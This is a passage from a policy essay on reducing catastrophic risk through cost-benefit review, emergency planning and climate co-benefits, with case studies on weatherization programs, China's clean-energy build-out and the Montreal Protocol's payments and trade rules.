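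They argue that the most effective ways to reduce existential risk also save present lives cheaply, so the cost-benefit policy would already fund them. After that, each further measure has less risk left to remove. For example, they suppose a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people in the next decade, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, which makes the total risk 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and early detection would halve the chance that one becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but the second one adopted would remove only a quarter of a point.

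Some measures would do little for people alive today, such as refuges where a small group could survive and rebuild civilization. Shulman and Thornley would justify spending on these by counting what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. The Justice Department has done something similar by considering what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each for refuges, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them.

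The claim that the cost-benefit policy achieves "almost as much" is plausible for pandemics, but Shulman and Thornley don't estimate the total effect of either policy. Their example also assumes that each measure works without the other, which is not always true. For instance, a test for dangerous AI systems does little good if nobody can stop the release of a system that fails it. AI accounts for most of the existential risk in Ord's figures, and Shulman and Thornley count slowing down dangerous technologies as too burdensome for the public. If slowing AI development were much more effective than safety research, the two policies could lead to very different levels of risk.

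### Why the test is seldom run

Governments may never run a cost-benefit test on a measure that would pass it. Livermore (2022) argues in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, that the main obstacle in the United States is institutional. Better methods for valuing catastrophes would help, but many measures against catastrophic risk would already pass under existing methods.

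The process begins when an agency decides to write a rule. The agency estimates the rule's costs and benefits. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House, reviews the estimates and may ask for changes. Opponents can later challenge the rule in court. Nobody formally asks whether the agency should have worked on a more valuable rule instead, or why another agency has proposed nothing.

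Livermore doubts that agencies regulate everything they can and need only restraint, the conditions under which such a system would work well. To issue a rule, an agency has to collect data, invite public comments, give reasons and risk losing in court after years of work. It has few such duties if it does nothing, and courts very rarely order it to act. Livermore thinks that government makes catastrophic risks worse mainly by failing to act, so the review misses the decisions that matter most.

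Many of these risks also lack an agency that is clearly responsible for them. In 2022, Livermore could name the Environmental Protection Agency for climate change but no equivalent for advanced AI or bioengineering. Experts had warned of a severe pandemic for years before COVID-19, but responsibility for pandemics was divided among cities, states and several federal agencies.

OIRA has occasionally prompted agencies to act. Under President George W. Bush, it sent a dozen public "prompt letters" asking agencies to consider particular measures. One encouraged the Food and Drug Administration to finish a rule requiring labels to list trans fats. President Obama ordered agencies to re-examine their existing rules, which led to several hundred proposed changes that were expected to save billions of dollars. Livermore proposes a similar review for catastrophic risks, in which OIRA would collect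 ideas from agencies and the public and recommend those whose benefits justify their costs, but concedes that the earlier efforts had modest results and may have distracted agencies from better work. OIRA would also need more staff, and a president would have to want the review.

Livermore's paper makes a legal and political argument and doesn't measure how many good proposals the current process misses. It does expose a gap in Shulman and Thornley's plan. Most of their program is public spending, which Congress controls, but the cost-benefit requirement applies to regulations. Even a perfect regulatory review would not oblige Congress to fund a vaccine program. A cost-benefit test also counts gains to the whole population, while the adoption condition depends on what the decision-maker gains. Shulman and Thornley recognize that politicians have little incentive to promote measures against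 risks that few voters know about.

### From flood planning to pandemic budgets

Mainstreaming can avoid the need for a separate political decision. Baum gives an example from disaster management, where the method began. A coastal town's planners already decide where people may build and where roads and hospitals should go. If they add a map of likely storm surges (seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore) to that process, each later decision can take flooding into account, and the protection lasts as long as the buildings do.

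The method is still incomplete in the field that developed it. In 2026, a council reviewing the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) recommended better flood-risk information and land-use changes to prevent building in flood plains, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Disaster Policy Nerds Explain the Good, Bad, and Ugly in FEMA Review*.

Public health looks like an ideal place to apply mainstreaming to catastrophic risk, because stronger health agencies also help against ordinary outbreaks. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019. After COVID-19, the Biden administration used its 2023 budget to request $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics and other biological threats.

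Congress provided very little of the requested money. Shulman and Thornley report that the PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022 contained only about $2 billion in new spending to prevent future pandemics. The Build Back Better Act originally included $2.7 billion for the same purpose, but Congress cut it when turning the bill into the Inflation Reduction Act. Spending on pandemic prevention has not grown much since 2019. Without the money, most of the proposed program could not produce results to judge. The request came soon after a pandemic had killed more than a million Americans, so unfamiliarity with the benefits of prevention can't explain the failure. Congress chose other priorities while bargaining over a large bill, even though established agencies were in place to carry out the prevention work.

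A bigger health budget would not necessarily protect against the worst pandemics. Shulman and Thornley judge much of the existing spending "ill-suited" to the most extreme biological threats. They propose a detection network, the Nucleic Acid Observatory, that would monitor wastewater and waterways for changes in the biological agents present, so it could find a pathogen that nobody was looking for. The same equipment would detect ordinary outbreaks, which makes it hard to keep the everyday benefit while giving up the protection against catastrophe. But the network would cost about $18 billion to build and $10 billion a year to run, more than three times the whole biosecurity budget of 2019. A health agency concerned only with familiar diseases might prefer cheaper tests for those diseases.

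### Catastrophe in emergency planning

In December 2022, Congress made catastrophic risk part of federal emergency planning by passing the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as a small part of the annual defense authorization law. An earlier Senate version would have required the president to set up an interagency committee on catastrophic risk. The final version gave the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary gained no new authority except to coordinate the required assessments and reports.

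The Act requires a report to Congress within a year and then every ten years. The U.S. Code requires expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. The secretary must also add a catastrophic annex to each plan for coordinating federal agencies in a disaster. The annex must explain how the government would meet the population's basic needs.

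Planners writing the annex must assume that a catastrophe has disabled several levels of critical infrastructure, that state and local governments are hit equally hard or barely functioning, and that the military is fighting a war or otherwise unable to give much help. These assumptions matter because ordinary disaster response relies on help from places that escaped the damage. After a hurricane, other states can send crews and supplies, but in a global catastrophe they may need help themselves.

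The department asked a research center run by RAND, a policy research organization, to carry out the assessment. RAND announced the result, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), in a newsletter titled *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), about ten months after the report to Congress was due. The assessment covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Willis and colleagues found that overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade because of human activities, while the risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes would stay level or fall.

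The evidence was best for the natural hazards. Willis and colleagues estimated that a supervolcano erupts about once every 15,000 years. For nuclear war, they cited estimates for this century ranging from negligible to more than 80%. They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain", and their summary gives no combined probability for all six threats. Cost-benefit analysts therefore still lack a number they need, since Shulman and Thornley's result can change when the risk estimate falls by a factor of ten, and the estimates for nuclear war vary by more than that.

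Willis and colleagues advise governments to develop plans once they have adequate evidence about a risk, and to fund research where they don't. They also want planning methods that can handle uncertainty research won't remove. If officials follow only the advice to wait for evidence, they will prepare last for AI and engineered pandemics, which Shulman and Thornley consider among the most important risks.

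The assessment is the clearest result of the Act so far. It is unclear whether the department has written the annexes or whether FEMA has held the national exercise meant to test them. FEMA must hold the exercise within a year after the department adds the annexes, and the department must report to Congress within a year after the exercise. But the Act sets no deadline for the annexes, so the department can delay both the exercise and the report indefinitely by not finishing them.

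### Where ordinary routines stop short

The OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* helps explain why risk assessments may lead to so little action. Its study of the United States, which draws heavily on an interview with a government official, found no unified process in homeland security for connecting risk assessments to plans and budgets. The official said that leaders may be reluctant to take responsibility for a new risk without extra money, because they could be blamed for failure. Even though the procedure already exists, such a leader gains nothing by accepting the job.

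US emergency planning has traditionally followed an "all-hazards" approach, which builds capabilities useful in many kinds of disaster, such as communications and medical care. This suits mainstreaming because officials don't need to agree on which catastrophe is most likely. But the OECD found that the United States manages familiar risks much better than unprecedented ones. Unlike a known problem, a risk with no history may fall outside every agency's authority.

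All-hazards planning also deals mainly with what happens after a disaster begins. Emergency managers can stockpile food for a nuclear war, for example, but they don't decide whether missiles stay on alert. This limitation is serious for AI. Willis and colleagues list ways to prevent harm from AI but consider response and recovery "not applicable" because the possible events are so uncertain.

The planning system has changed since Congress passed the Act. In March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that gave states, local governments and individuals a larger part in preparedness. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) describes a shift in infrastructure policy from an all-hazards approach to a "risk-informed" one. The order called for a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days and a National Risk Register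 within 240, according to BillTrack50's *Executive Order*. The register could draw attention to catastrophic risks if it took account of severity as well as likelihood, though it would tend to leave them out if it gave priority to dangers with good statistics.

The order fits poorly with the catastrophic annex because it relies more on state and local governments, while the Act requires planners to assume that those governments can barely function. A state also has less reason than the federal government to prevent a global catastrophe, because an even smaller share of the benefit would go to its own residents.

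A measure built into an existing routine depends on that routine's survival, and more changes to FEMA may follow. The council reviewing the agency wanted its recommendations phased in over two to three years, and many would probably need new laws, according to the Congressional Research Service.

State and local governments must assess their preparedness every year to receive certain FEMA grants (Government Accountability Office, *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*). In *Improving Assessments in Emergency Management*, Barnosky, Lauland and colleagues (2024) recommend giving these governments more tools and guidance for emerging risks. FEMA could, for example, supply a ready-made scenario in which power fails nationwide and no neighboring state can send help. States would have a reason to complete it because they want the grants, and it would show how much their plans depend on outside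 help.

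## Climate measures adopted for health, money and energy security

Baum took the idea of co-benefits from climate policy, where researchers have had the most chance to test it. Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide (CO2), which warms the planet, along with fine particles and gases that damage the lungs and heart. A city that closes a coal plant to clean its air therefore also cuts its CO2 emissions, even if climate played no part in the decision. A household that insulates its attic to save on heating also cuts emissions, as does a country that switches to electric cars to import less oil.

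These co-benefits go mostly to people nearby and start within months or years, while the climate benefit is shared by the whole world and much of it comes decades later. In the adoption condition, a mayor who counts only local residents gives the climate benefit a tiny weight, *w*, so the value of cleaner air, *g*, has to cover nearly all of the cost.

Chang, Erbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *A global evidence map of human well-being and biodiversity co-benefits*, make the same case for protecting forests and changing how people farm. Benefits that arrive soon and locally can give a community its own reason to supply a global public good. With the help of language models, they sorted more than two million papers and found about 257,000 on the side effects of such measures. Fewer than 2% of those contained information on costs. The map counts studies but doesn't record whether the effects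 were good or bad. Several countries in West and Central Africa with great potential for such measures have few studies, so an official there would struggle to tell whether a project meets the adoption condition.

### What cleaner air is worth

Economists value the health gain from a climate measure by estimating how many deaths the cut in pollution prevents, multiplying by the value of a statistical life, and dividing by the tonnes of CO2 avoided. Suppose a coal plant emits a million tonnes of CO2 each year and its pollution kills 20 people each year. At $7 million per life, closing the plant brings a health gain of $140 per tonne. If the same plant stood in a sparsely populated region and killed two people a year, the gain would be $14 per tonne.

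Published estimates of the air-quality benefits of cutting carbon dioxide vary just as widely. Nemet, Holloway and Meier (2010), in *Implications of incorporating air-quality co-benefits into climate change policymaking*, found values from $2 to $196 per tonne in earlier studies, with a mean of $49 and the highest values in developing countries. West, Smith and colleagues (2013), in *Co-benefits of mitigating global greenhouse gas emissions for future air quality and human health*, modeled the whole world and estimated an average benefit of $50 to $380 per tonne, which was more than the cost of the cuts in their scenarios for 2030 and 2050. The estimates depend heavily on which fuel a measure replaces, how many people live downwind, and what value the analyst puts on a life.

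In *How Much Carbon Pricing Is in Countries' Own Interests?*, Parry, Veung and Heine (2014) calculated the CO2 price that each of the 20 largest emitters should charge if it ignored the climate and counted only its other domestic gains, mainly cleaner air. The average was $57.50 per tonne for 2010, and prices set this way would have lowered global emissions by about 11%.

Most of those countries charged far less. Coal companies and drivers notice a new charge immediately, but people who avoid a heart attack because of the policy never find out.

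### The claim that many cuts save money

The consulting firm McKinsey made the best-known case that many emission cuts pay for themselves, using a chart called a cost curve. Each bar is one measure, such as better insulation or a wind farm. The bar's width is the amount of CO2 the measure could avoid in a year, and its height is the cost per tonne avoided. The bars run from the cheapest measure to the most expensive, and many at the cheap end lie below zero, which means that the measure saves money. For example, insulation that costs $1,000, saves $1,500 on heating and avoids 10 tonnes of CO2 has a cost of −$50 per tonne.

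Baum's point about energy efficiency relies on the 2007 version of this work. If the savings are so large, it is odd that so many households forgo them. Economists have usually explained this by a lack of information, trouble borrowing, or split incentives between landlords and tenants. *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) tested a simpler explanation, that the savings are smaller than engineers predict.

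The federal Weatherization Assistance Program has insulated homes and replaced furnaces for more than seven million low-income households since 1976. The improvements are free to the household, and the program pays only for those that an engineering model predicts will save more than they cost. An experiment on the program covered 34,161 Michigan households that appeared to be eligible, and researchers could match 28,888 of them to energy records.

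The researchers couldn't forbid anyone to apply, so they encouraged about a quarter of the households, chosen at random, to do so. Field staff made almost 7,000 home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls, most of them automated, and helped people with the paperwork. Even so, only about 6% of the encouraged households had the work done, compared with less than 1% of the others.

The team could still measure the savings from that small difference. Suppose the encouraged group as a whole uses 1% less energy than the other group, and its share of improved homes is five percentage points higher. If the campaign affected energy use only through the improvements, the extra improved homes must have cut their use by 20%. The team's actual estimate was about 20%.

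The work cost $4,585 per home on average. The engineering model had projected savings worth $9,810 over the life of the improvements, more than twice the cost, but the central estimate of the actual savings was $2,349, about half the cost. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the engineers' error, because the model discounts future savings at 3% a year, while $2,349 corresponds to a rate of about 6%. Annual savings, a fairer comparison, were $232 per home, or 36% of the projected $653. Whatever the discount rate, the savings were less than the cost, and even the most favorable assumptions brought them to only about 76% of it.

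Fowlie and colleagues also calculated the program's cost per tonne of CO2 avoided. It was $38 based on the projected savings, equal to the US government's estimate of the damage a tonne does, but about $200 based on the actual savings.

People who can heat a home more cheaply may choose to keep it warmer, which uses up some of the savings. Economists call this the rebound effect. The team checked for it by measuring indoor temperatures in homes on cold days. The improved homes were at most slightly warmer, and their thermostats were set a little lower, so rebound couldn't explain the shortfall. A likelier cause was that the engineering model had overestimated the homes' gas use before the work by more than 25%.

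### Hidden costs and better-run programs

Low take-up is a second problem for the cost curve, besides the low savings. Households turned down free work worth about $5,000. To apply, they had to produce utility bills, proof of earnings, the deed to the home and social security cards for every resident, and some then waited more than a year. Engineers' estimates omit this trouble, but households count it as part of *c*. An advocate would also have to add the cost of the encouragement campaign, which was more than $1,000 for each additional home improved.

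NASCSP, an association of the state officials who run the program, called an earlier version of the study "seriously flawed" and said that it did not assess the benefits in a balanced way. The Department of Energy had estimated that the typical job provides nearly $5,000 in benefits from prevented deaths, in addition to the energy saved. If that is right, the work is easily worth its cost, but the evidence is poor. Fowlie and colleagues traced the figure to a survey question about whether anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too cold or too hot, and to a chain of assumptions used to turn the answers into an estimate of deaths prevented. The department also left out the harm from higher levels of radon and formaldehyde in tighter homes.

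Energy savings in Illinois were more encouraging. In *Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs*, Christensen, Francisco and colleagues (2021) examined more than 9,800 homes in the same federal program and found that the average home got 51% of the projected savings. Errors in the engineering model, especially about wall insulation, explained up to 41% of the shortfall. The shortfall would also have been up to 43% smaller if every contractor's work had matched that of the best 5%. The rebound effect explained no more than 6%.

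Returns also varied widely between homes. About 42% saved enough energy to justify the spending, while the worst projects lost a lot of money. A program with a negative average return can therefore still include many good investments, and one that chose its homes better could keep those and drop the rest.

Christensen, Francisco and Myers (2025), in *Incentive-Based Pay and Building Decarbonization*, randomly offered home weatherization contractors a bonus for sealing air leaks beyond a target. Inspectors could check the work by drawing air out of the house with a large fan and measuring how much leaked back in. The experiment ran from 2018 to 2019 and covered 1,698 contracts, according to J-PAL's *The Effect of Incentive-Based Pay in the Weatherization Assistance Program*. The bonuses raised natural gas savings by 24% and brought between $5.39 and $14.53 in social benefits for each dollar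 invested. Contractors didn't neglect their other tasks to earn them.

A 24% improvement would have raised savings in the Michigan program from $2,349 to about $2,900, still well below the cost, so the program would also have needed better targeting. The cheap end of the cost curve exists but is smaller than McKinsey's chart implied, and finding it requires measuring real homes. An advocate who promises an official savings based on an engineering model risks losing that official's trust if energy bills show smaller savings.

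### Does talking about co-benefits persuade people?

Many advocates also use co-benefits to persuade people to support climate policy. In *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world*, Bain, Milfont and colleagues (2016) asked 6,196 people in 24 countries what they thought society would be like if it acted on climate change. People were more willing to act if they believed that action would bring economic and scientific development, or that it would make the community more caring. Each belief was linked to willingness about as strongly as the belief that climate change is important, and the links were similar among people who doubted that climate change is real. Beliefs about pollution and disease, which the survey also covered, did not stand out in the same way, which is a concern for anyone planning to campaign mainly on health.

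In *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, Bernauer and McGrath (2016) found that giving people reasons other than climate risk for cutting emissions did little or nothing to increase support. Their two survey experiments, with 1,675 participants in total, randomly assigned people to read either the usual argument about climate risk or one about new technology and green jobs, stronger communities, or better health.

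The two studies measured different things. Bain and colleagues compared people who already held different beliefs, so they couldn't tell whether the beliefs caused the willingness to act. People who like climate policy for other reasons may also expect benefits from it. Randomly assigning people to read a short text avoids that problem, but it tests only the effect of the text, and a paragraph about green jobs may not change a reader's beliefs about the economy. It is quite possible that beliefs about co-benefits matter but that brief messages rarely change them.

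A much larger test of short messages has since found similarly small effects. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 brief exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. None was a plain co-benefit message, so the study doesn't settle the disagreement. The exercise that raised policy support most, by only 2.6%, asked people to write a letter to a child who would read it decades later. An appeal that looked only decades ahead therefore did at least as well for policy support as any other exercise, although advocates of win-win measures often assume that talk of future generations is a weak motivator.

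Even the best message can change only what people believe about a measure's benefits, while a policy can provide the benefits themselves. In the Michigan campaign, households received accurate information about a very generous offer, and most still didn't take it up. By contrast, a driver who buys an electric car because it is cheaper to run needs no message about the climate. The weak results on framing are therefore much stronger evidence against slogans than against measures with a real *g*.

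### Cleaner air without less carbon dioxide

A government that wants a real co-benefit, such as cleaner air, can also choose a way to get it that does not cut CO2 emissions. Power companies can fit their chimneys with filters that catch soot and scrubbers that spray the smoke with a limestone mixture to absorb sulfur dioxide. This equipment does not remove the CO2, and because it needs power to run, the plant burns slightly more coal for each unit of electricity it sells.

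Cleaning a coal plant's smoke also removes most of the health benefit of closing the plant later, so the country has much less local reason to give up coal. In the earlier example, closing a coal plant brought a health gain of $140 per tonne of CO2. If the owner first installs scrubbers that remove 90% of the harmful pollution, the gain falls to $14 per tonne.

Scrubbers also affect the climate by removing sulfur dioxide, which forms sulfate particles that reflect sunlight and so hide some of the warming from greenhouse gases. In *East Asian aerosol cleanup has likely contributed to the recent acceleration in global warming*, Samset, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) used eight climate models to simulate a 75% cut in East Asia's sulfur emissions, like the one since about 2010. The simulated cut warmed the world by about 0.07°C (±0.05°C). Clean-air policy on its own can therefore add to warming,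 but the pollution is still worth cutting because it kills people every year.

Closing a coal plant ends its emissions of sulfate as well as CO2. Sulfate particles cool the climate but wash out of the air within days or weeks, while the CO2 the plant has already emitted stays for centuries. The cooling is therefore lost first, and the benefit of lower CO2 emissions builds up slowly. Of the two policies, only cutting CO2 limits warming in the long run.

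### China's clean-energy build-out

China is the largest example of a country slowing its emissions growth for its own reasons. *Clean energy drove more than a third of China's GDP growth*, from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, valued the country's clean-energy industries at 15.4 trillion yuan ($2.1 trillion) in 2025, or 11.4% of the economy. Electric vehicles, batteries and solar power made up two-thirds of that. Without the clean-energy industries, the economy would have grown by 3.5% instead of 5.0% and missed the government's target.

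Energy security is the other main motive. Analysts quoted in *China marks new green energy breakthrough as renewables top 40%* (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times, said the shift to renewables would strengthen China's strategic energy security. A crisis in the Strait of Hormuz strengthened this case in 2026 by disrupting oil supplies from the Persian Gulf. China imported 32% less oil in the second quarter than a year earlier, according to Myllyvirta's *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (2026). People drove their electric cars more, and in the first half of the year these cars displaced more oil than the United Kingdom used. By September, electric models made up 67% of new passenger cars.

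A government's motives are hard to prove, but climate targets are a poor explanation for China's wind and solar build-out. The official goal for 2026 was to add "over 200" gigawatts of wind and solar capacity, while the industry association expected more than 300, according to Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's CO2 emissions have now been 'flat or falling' for 21 months*. China also missed an explicit carbon target, cutting emissions per unit of economic output by 12% between 2020 and 2025 instead of the planned 18%.

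The effect on emissions is real but still small.

| Period | CO2 emissions, change from a year earlier | Coal-fired electricity, change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | −0.3% | −1.9% |
| First half of 2026 | Up marginally | +3.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | −3.1% | −3.3% |

Myllyvirta (2026) calculates in *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* that the third-quarter fall in China's CO2 emissions was the largest since the Covid lockdowns of 2022 and left emissions down 0.5% for the year to date. Coal's share of China's electricity fell to 49.7% in the first half of 2026, below half for the first time, according to Xinhua's *China's coal-fired power output share falls below 50 pct for first time* (2026).

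Clean energy doesn't account for all of the changes in these figures. China's emissions from fossil fuels rose by 0.1% in 2025, and its total fell only because it made less cement as construction shrank. The Hormuz crisis cut oil use in 2026, and some of that fall may reverse. A better measure of the clean energy build-out is how much growth in emissions it prevented. Electricity demand rose by 520 terawatt-hours in 2025, and solar, wind and nuclear plants supplied about 530 terawatt-hours more than the year before. Coal plants generating that much would have emitted nearly half a billion tonnes of CO2, or about 4% of China's total.

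China's interest in energy security also supports coal, because the country mines it at home. Companies opened 78 gigawatts of new coal plants in 2025 and proposed a record 161 gigawatts more, according to CREA's *Built to peak*. In the first half of 2026 they opened another 30 gigawatts and retired only 2.7, according to CREA's *Built for backup, contracted to run* (2026). Factories that turn coal into chemicals and fuel also appeal to China because it worries about imported oil. Emissions from the chemical industry grew by 12% in 2025, and without that growth China's total emissions would have fallen by about 2%.

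New coal plants don't always raise emissions, since many now run for fewer hours. But China's electricity market still favors coal, and grid operators sometimes switch off wind and solar farms that could have supplied the power. This waste helped push emissions up by 2% in the first quarter of 2026. Coal generation fell when the waste eased in the third quarter.

China would have built solar factories without outside advocates or a treaty like those that protect the ozone layer. Promotion could still add something to the rules for running coal plants and connecting wind farms, which are less settled. Planners promised in 2026 to reduce the waste and to approve new coal plants more sparingly, and in January the government made energy storage eligible for a payment that coal and gas plants already received for being available. Help with rules like these would make the build-out replace more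 coal.

China's economic interest in clean energy could also weaken. Growth in solar power has slowed under a new pricing system, and CREA warns that a continuing slowdown could turn the clean-energy industries into a drag on the economy. Other governments have changed course quickly, as the US Congress did when it cut clean-energy tax credits in 2025. China's factories and workers give its government a reason to avoid that, but its official plans would allow it. China aims to get about 30% of its electricity from wind and solar in 2030, up from about 22% in 2025. If demand grows as the main grid company forecasts, China could meet that target even if electricity from fossil fuels rose by 3% a year. Wind and solar would have to supply 37% to prevent any rise.

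### How much this lowers the risk of catastrophic warming

Warming depends on the total CO2 people have ever emitted, so the world keeps warming even if annual emissions stop rising. In *Climate Change 2021*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that each 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 causes about 0.45°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. China emits about 12 billion tonnes a year, which adds about 0.05°C per decade, and a 0.5% fall in annual emissions barely changes that figure.

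For catastrophic risk, the range of estimates of how much each tonne of CO2 warms the climate matters more than the central estimate. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, so another 75 years at that rate would add 3,000 billion tonnes. That would cause about 1.35°C of further warming on the central estimate and 1.9°C at the top of the likely range. Halving those emissions would avoid about 0.7°C in the first case and 0.95°C in the second. Cutting emissions therefore helps most if the climate is more sensitive than expected, which is also when a catastrophe is most likely. Nobody knows how much warming would threaten civilization, but any measure that permanently cuts CO2 emissions makes the worst outcomes less likely.

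The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much warming countries could prevent by acting in their own interest. If the 11% cut that Parry, Veung and Heine calculated lasted for all 75 years, it would avoid 330 billion tonnes of CO2, and so about 0.15°C of warming on the central estimate or 0.2°C at the top of the range. That gain is worthwhile, and the benefits of cleaner air would outweigh the policies' costs, but most of the danger would remain.

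That calculation used 2010 costs. Solar panels and batteries have since become far cheaper, largely because of Chinese manufacturing, and this may be the build-out's most important effect on the risk. Cheaper equipment lowers *c* in every country that buys it, including countries with clean air and no solar industry to protect. China's exports of clean-energy technology grew rapidly in 2025.

In 2015, Baum wrote that perhaps only concern for the far future could justify restructuring the whole industrial economy away from fossil fuels. Governments and companies now have commercial reasons to make part of that change, in electricity and road transport. They have much weaker reasons to cut emissions from steel, cement and long-distance flights, or to close a coal plant that already has scrubbers and years of working life left. Warming will continue until those emissions also stop or someone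 pays to remove as much CO2 from the air as they add.

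## Payments and trade terms that create an interest

Many climate measures also bring cleaner air or lower fuel bills, but some measures cost the people who must adopt them more than they bring in benefits. Other parties can then pay for the measure, make refusal expensive, or open a market in which compliance is profitable. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, used all three methods. The United States also used payment in the 1990s, when it bought uranium from Russian nuclear warheads and helped former Soviet states dismantle missiles and submarines.

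### How each tool changes the decision

A side payment is money, technology or another concession that one party gives another to make an agreement worthwhile for the recipient. In the adoption condition, it adds to the recipient's own gain, *g*. Suppose a country would spend $50 million to close its factories that make a harmful chemical and would gain health benefits worth $20 million, leaving it $30 million worse off. If other countries would gain $200 million from the closure, any payment between $30 million and $200 million leaves both sides better off.

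Paying a decision-maker to adopt a measure can't work if the others gain less from it than the decision-maker would lose, or if they can't afford to pay. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) gives inability to pay as one reason why a method that suited ozone doesn't suit climate change. The likely victims of warming are relatively poor and can't offer wealthy emitters enough to stop.

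Trade restrictions make it costly to stay out of a treaty. Suppose a country would be $100 million a year worse off if it joined, but would lose $5 million a year in trade for every member if it stayed out. When 10 countries have joined, staying out costs it $50 million, so it stays out. When more than 20 have joined, it does better to join, and its membership raises the pressure on the rest. Finus and Rübbelke found a weakness in private benefits such as cleaner air, which is that a country keeps them when it leaves a treaty. Trade restrictions address this because a country that leaves loses access to the members' markets.

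A country that joins a treaty only to escape a trade ban may be worse off than if the treaty did not exist. In that case, the treaty is not a win-win measure for that country, even though joining is its best choice.

New markets matter mainly to companies. Suppose a manufacturer earns $10 million a year from a harmful product and could earn $30 million from a safer substitute, but customers won't switch while the old product is cheaper. A ban on the old product would then raise the company's profits by $20 million a year, giving it a reason to lobby for the ban.

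### What the United States expected to gain

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974, the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift upward and destroy the ozone. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) reports that Americans quickly cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most of the remaining uses of CFCs as propellants, and few people missed them. When the United States began to seek international controls in 1983, it asked other countries to ban the uses it had already banned at home.

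By 1987 it wanted much deeper cuts, which the EPA favored but the Reagan administration's budget office viewed skeptically. A study by the Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the dispute by finding that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls. The EPA's own estimates supported the same conclusion.

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States | Net benefit |
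|---|---|---|---|
| The United States acts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | $1,352 billion |
| Other countries join the protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $3,554 billion |

On these figures, the United States would gain 65 times its costs even if no other country acted. But its own cuts would mostly just delay the loss of ozone, because other countries' emissions were growing. The EPA expected 50% of the ozone layer to disappear by 2100 with no controls, 49% if only the United States acted, and 1.2% with the protocol.

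Sunstein concludes that national self-interest drove American policy, and the documents support that. They also show some concern for the distant future, because the EPA counted skin cancer deaths as late as 2165 and used a relatively low discount rate, which gave distant deaths some weight. But the future people it counted were all Americans, and officials thought that even a rough comparison of costs and benefits justified controls.

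### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, disputed the science at first. A senior executive told a Senate panel that the link between chlorine and ozone was "purely speculative". In 1986 the company endorsed an international freeze on emissions, and it later pledged to phase out production.

The 1985 report of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica made denial harder. Sunstein considers DuPont's reasons unclear but thinks two commercial ones are likely. CFCs were not especially profitable, so defending them risked the company's reputation for little return. American producers had also made progress on substitutes, partly because of the earlier restrictions at home, and could expect to beat foreign rivals in a new market. DuPont warned that an agreement had to include as many countries as possible, since otherwise CFC production would move to countries that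 hadn't signed.

European producers had less to gain. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, and its government listened closely to its large producer, Imperial Chemical Industries. The European Community therefore proposed only a freeze, while the United States wanted a 95% cut. In Montreal they settled on a 50% cut by 1998. Once Imperial Chemical Industries saw the commercial opportunity in substitutes, it too changed its position, and in 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production.

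### Bringing in everyone else

A treaty among rich countries could have failed if the industry had moved to countries outside it. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Scott Barrett (2008) credits the Montreal Protocol's trade rules with preventing this. Members agreed not to trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out would lose its suppliers and customers in member countries. The protocol also took effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the members' market was large from the start.

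The threat was believable because an import ban would benefit members by keeping production from moving to non-members. According to Barrett, they never had to carry out the threat. Negotiators had also planned to ban goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as some electronics. Members dropped the idea after experts found that customs officers couldn't identify these goods.

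Developing countries still had reason to object. China and India pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the global population had used over 90% of the world's CFCs. Sunstein adds that skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin, so many of these countries expected smaller health benefits. The protocol let developing countries increase their CFC use for ten years before they had to cut it. In 1990 the members also created the Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost of switching. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

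The fund was cheap for what it achieved. It began with several hundred million dollars. By July 2007 rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion, about a tenth of the $21 billion that the EPA had expected the protocol to cost the United States alone. These countries split the bill using the formula for the United Nations' own budget, which saves them from arguing over each payment. In November 2026 the members approved another $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

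### Why the Kyoto Protocol did worse

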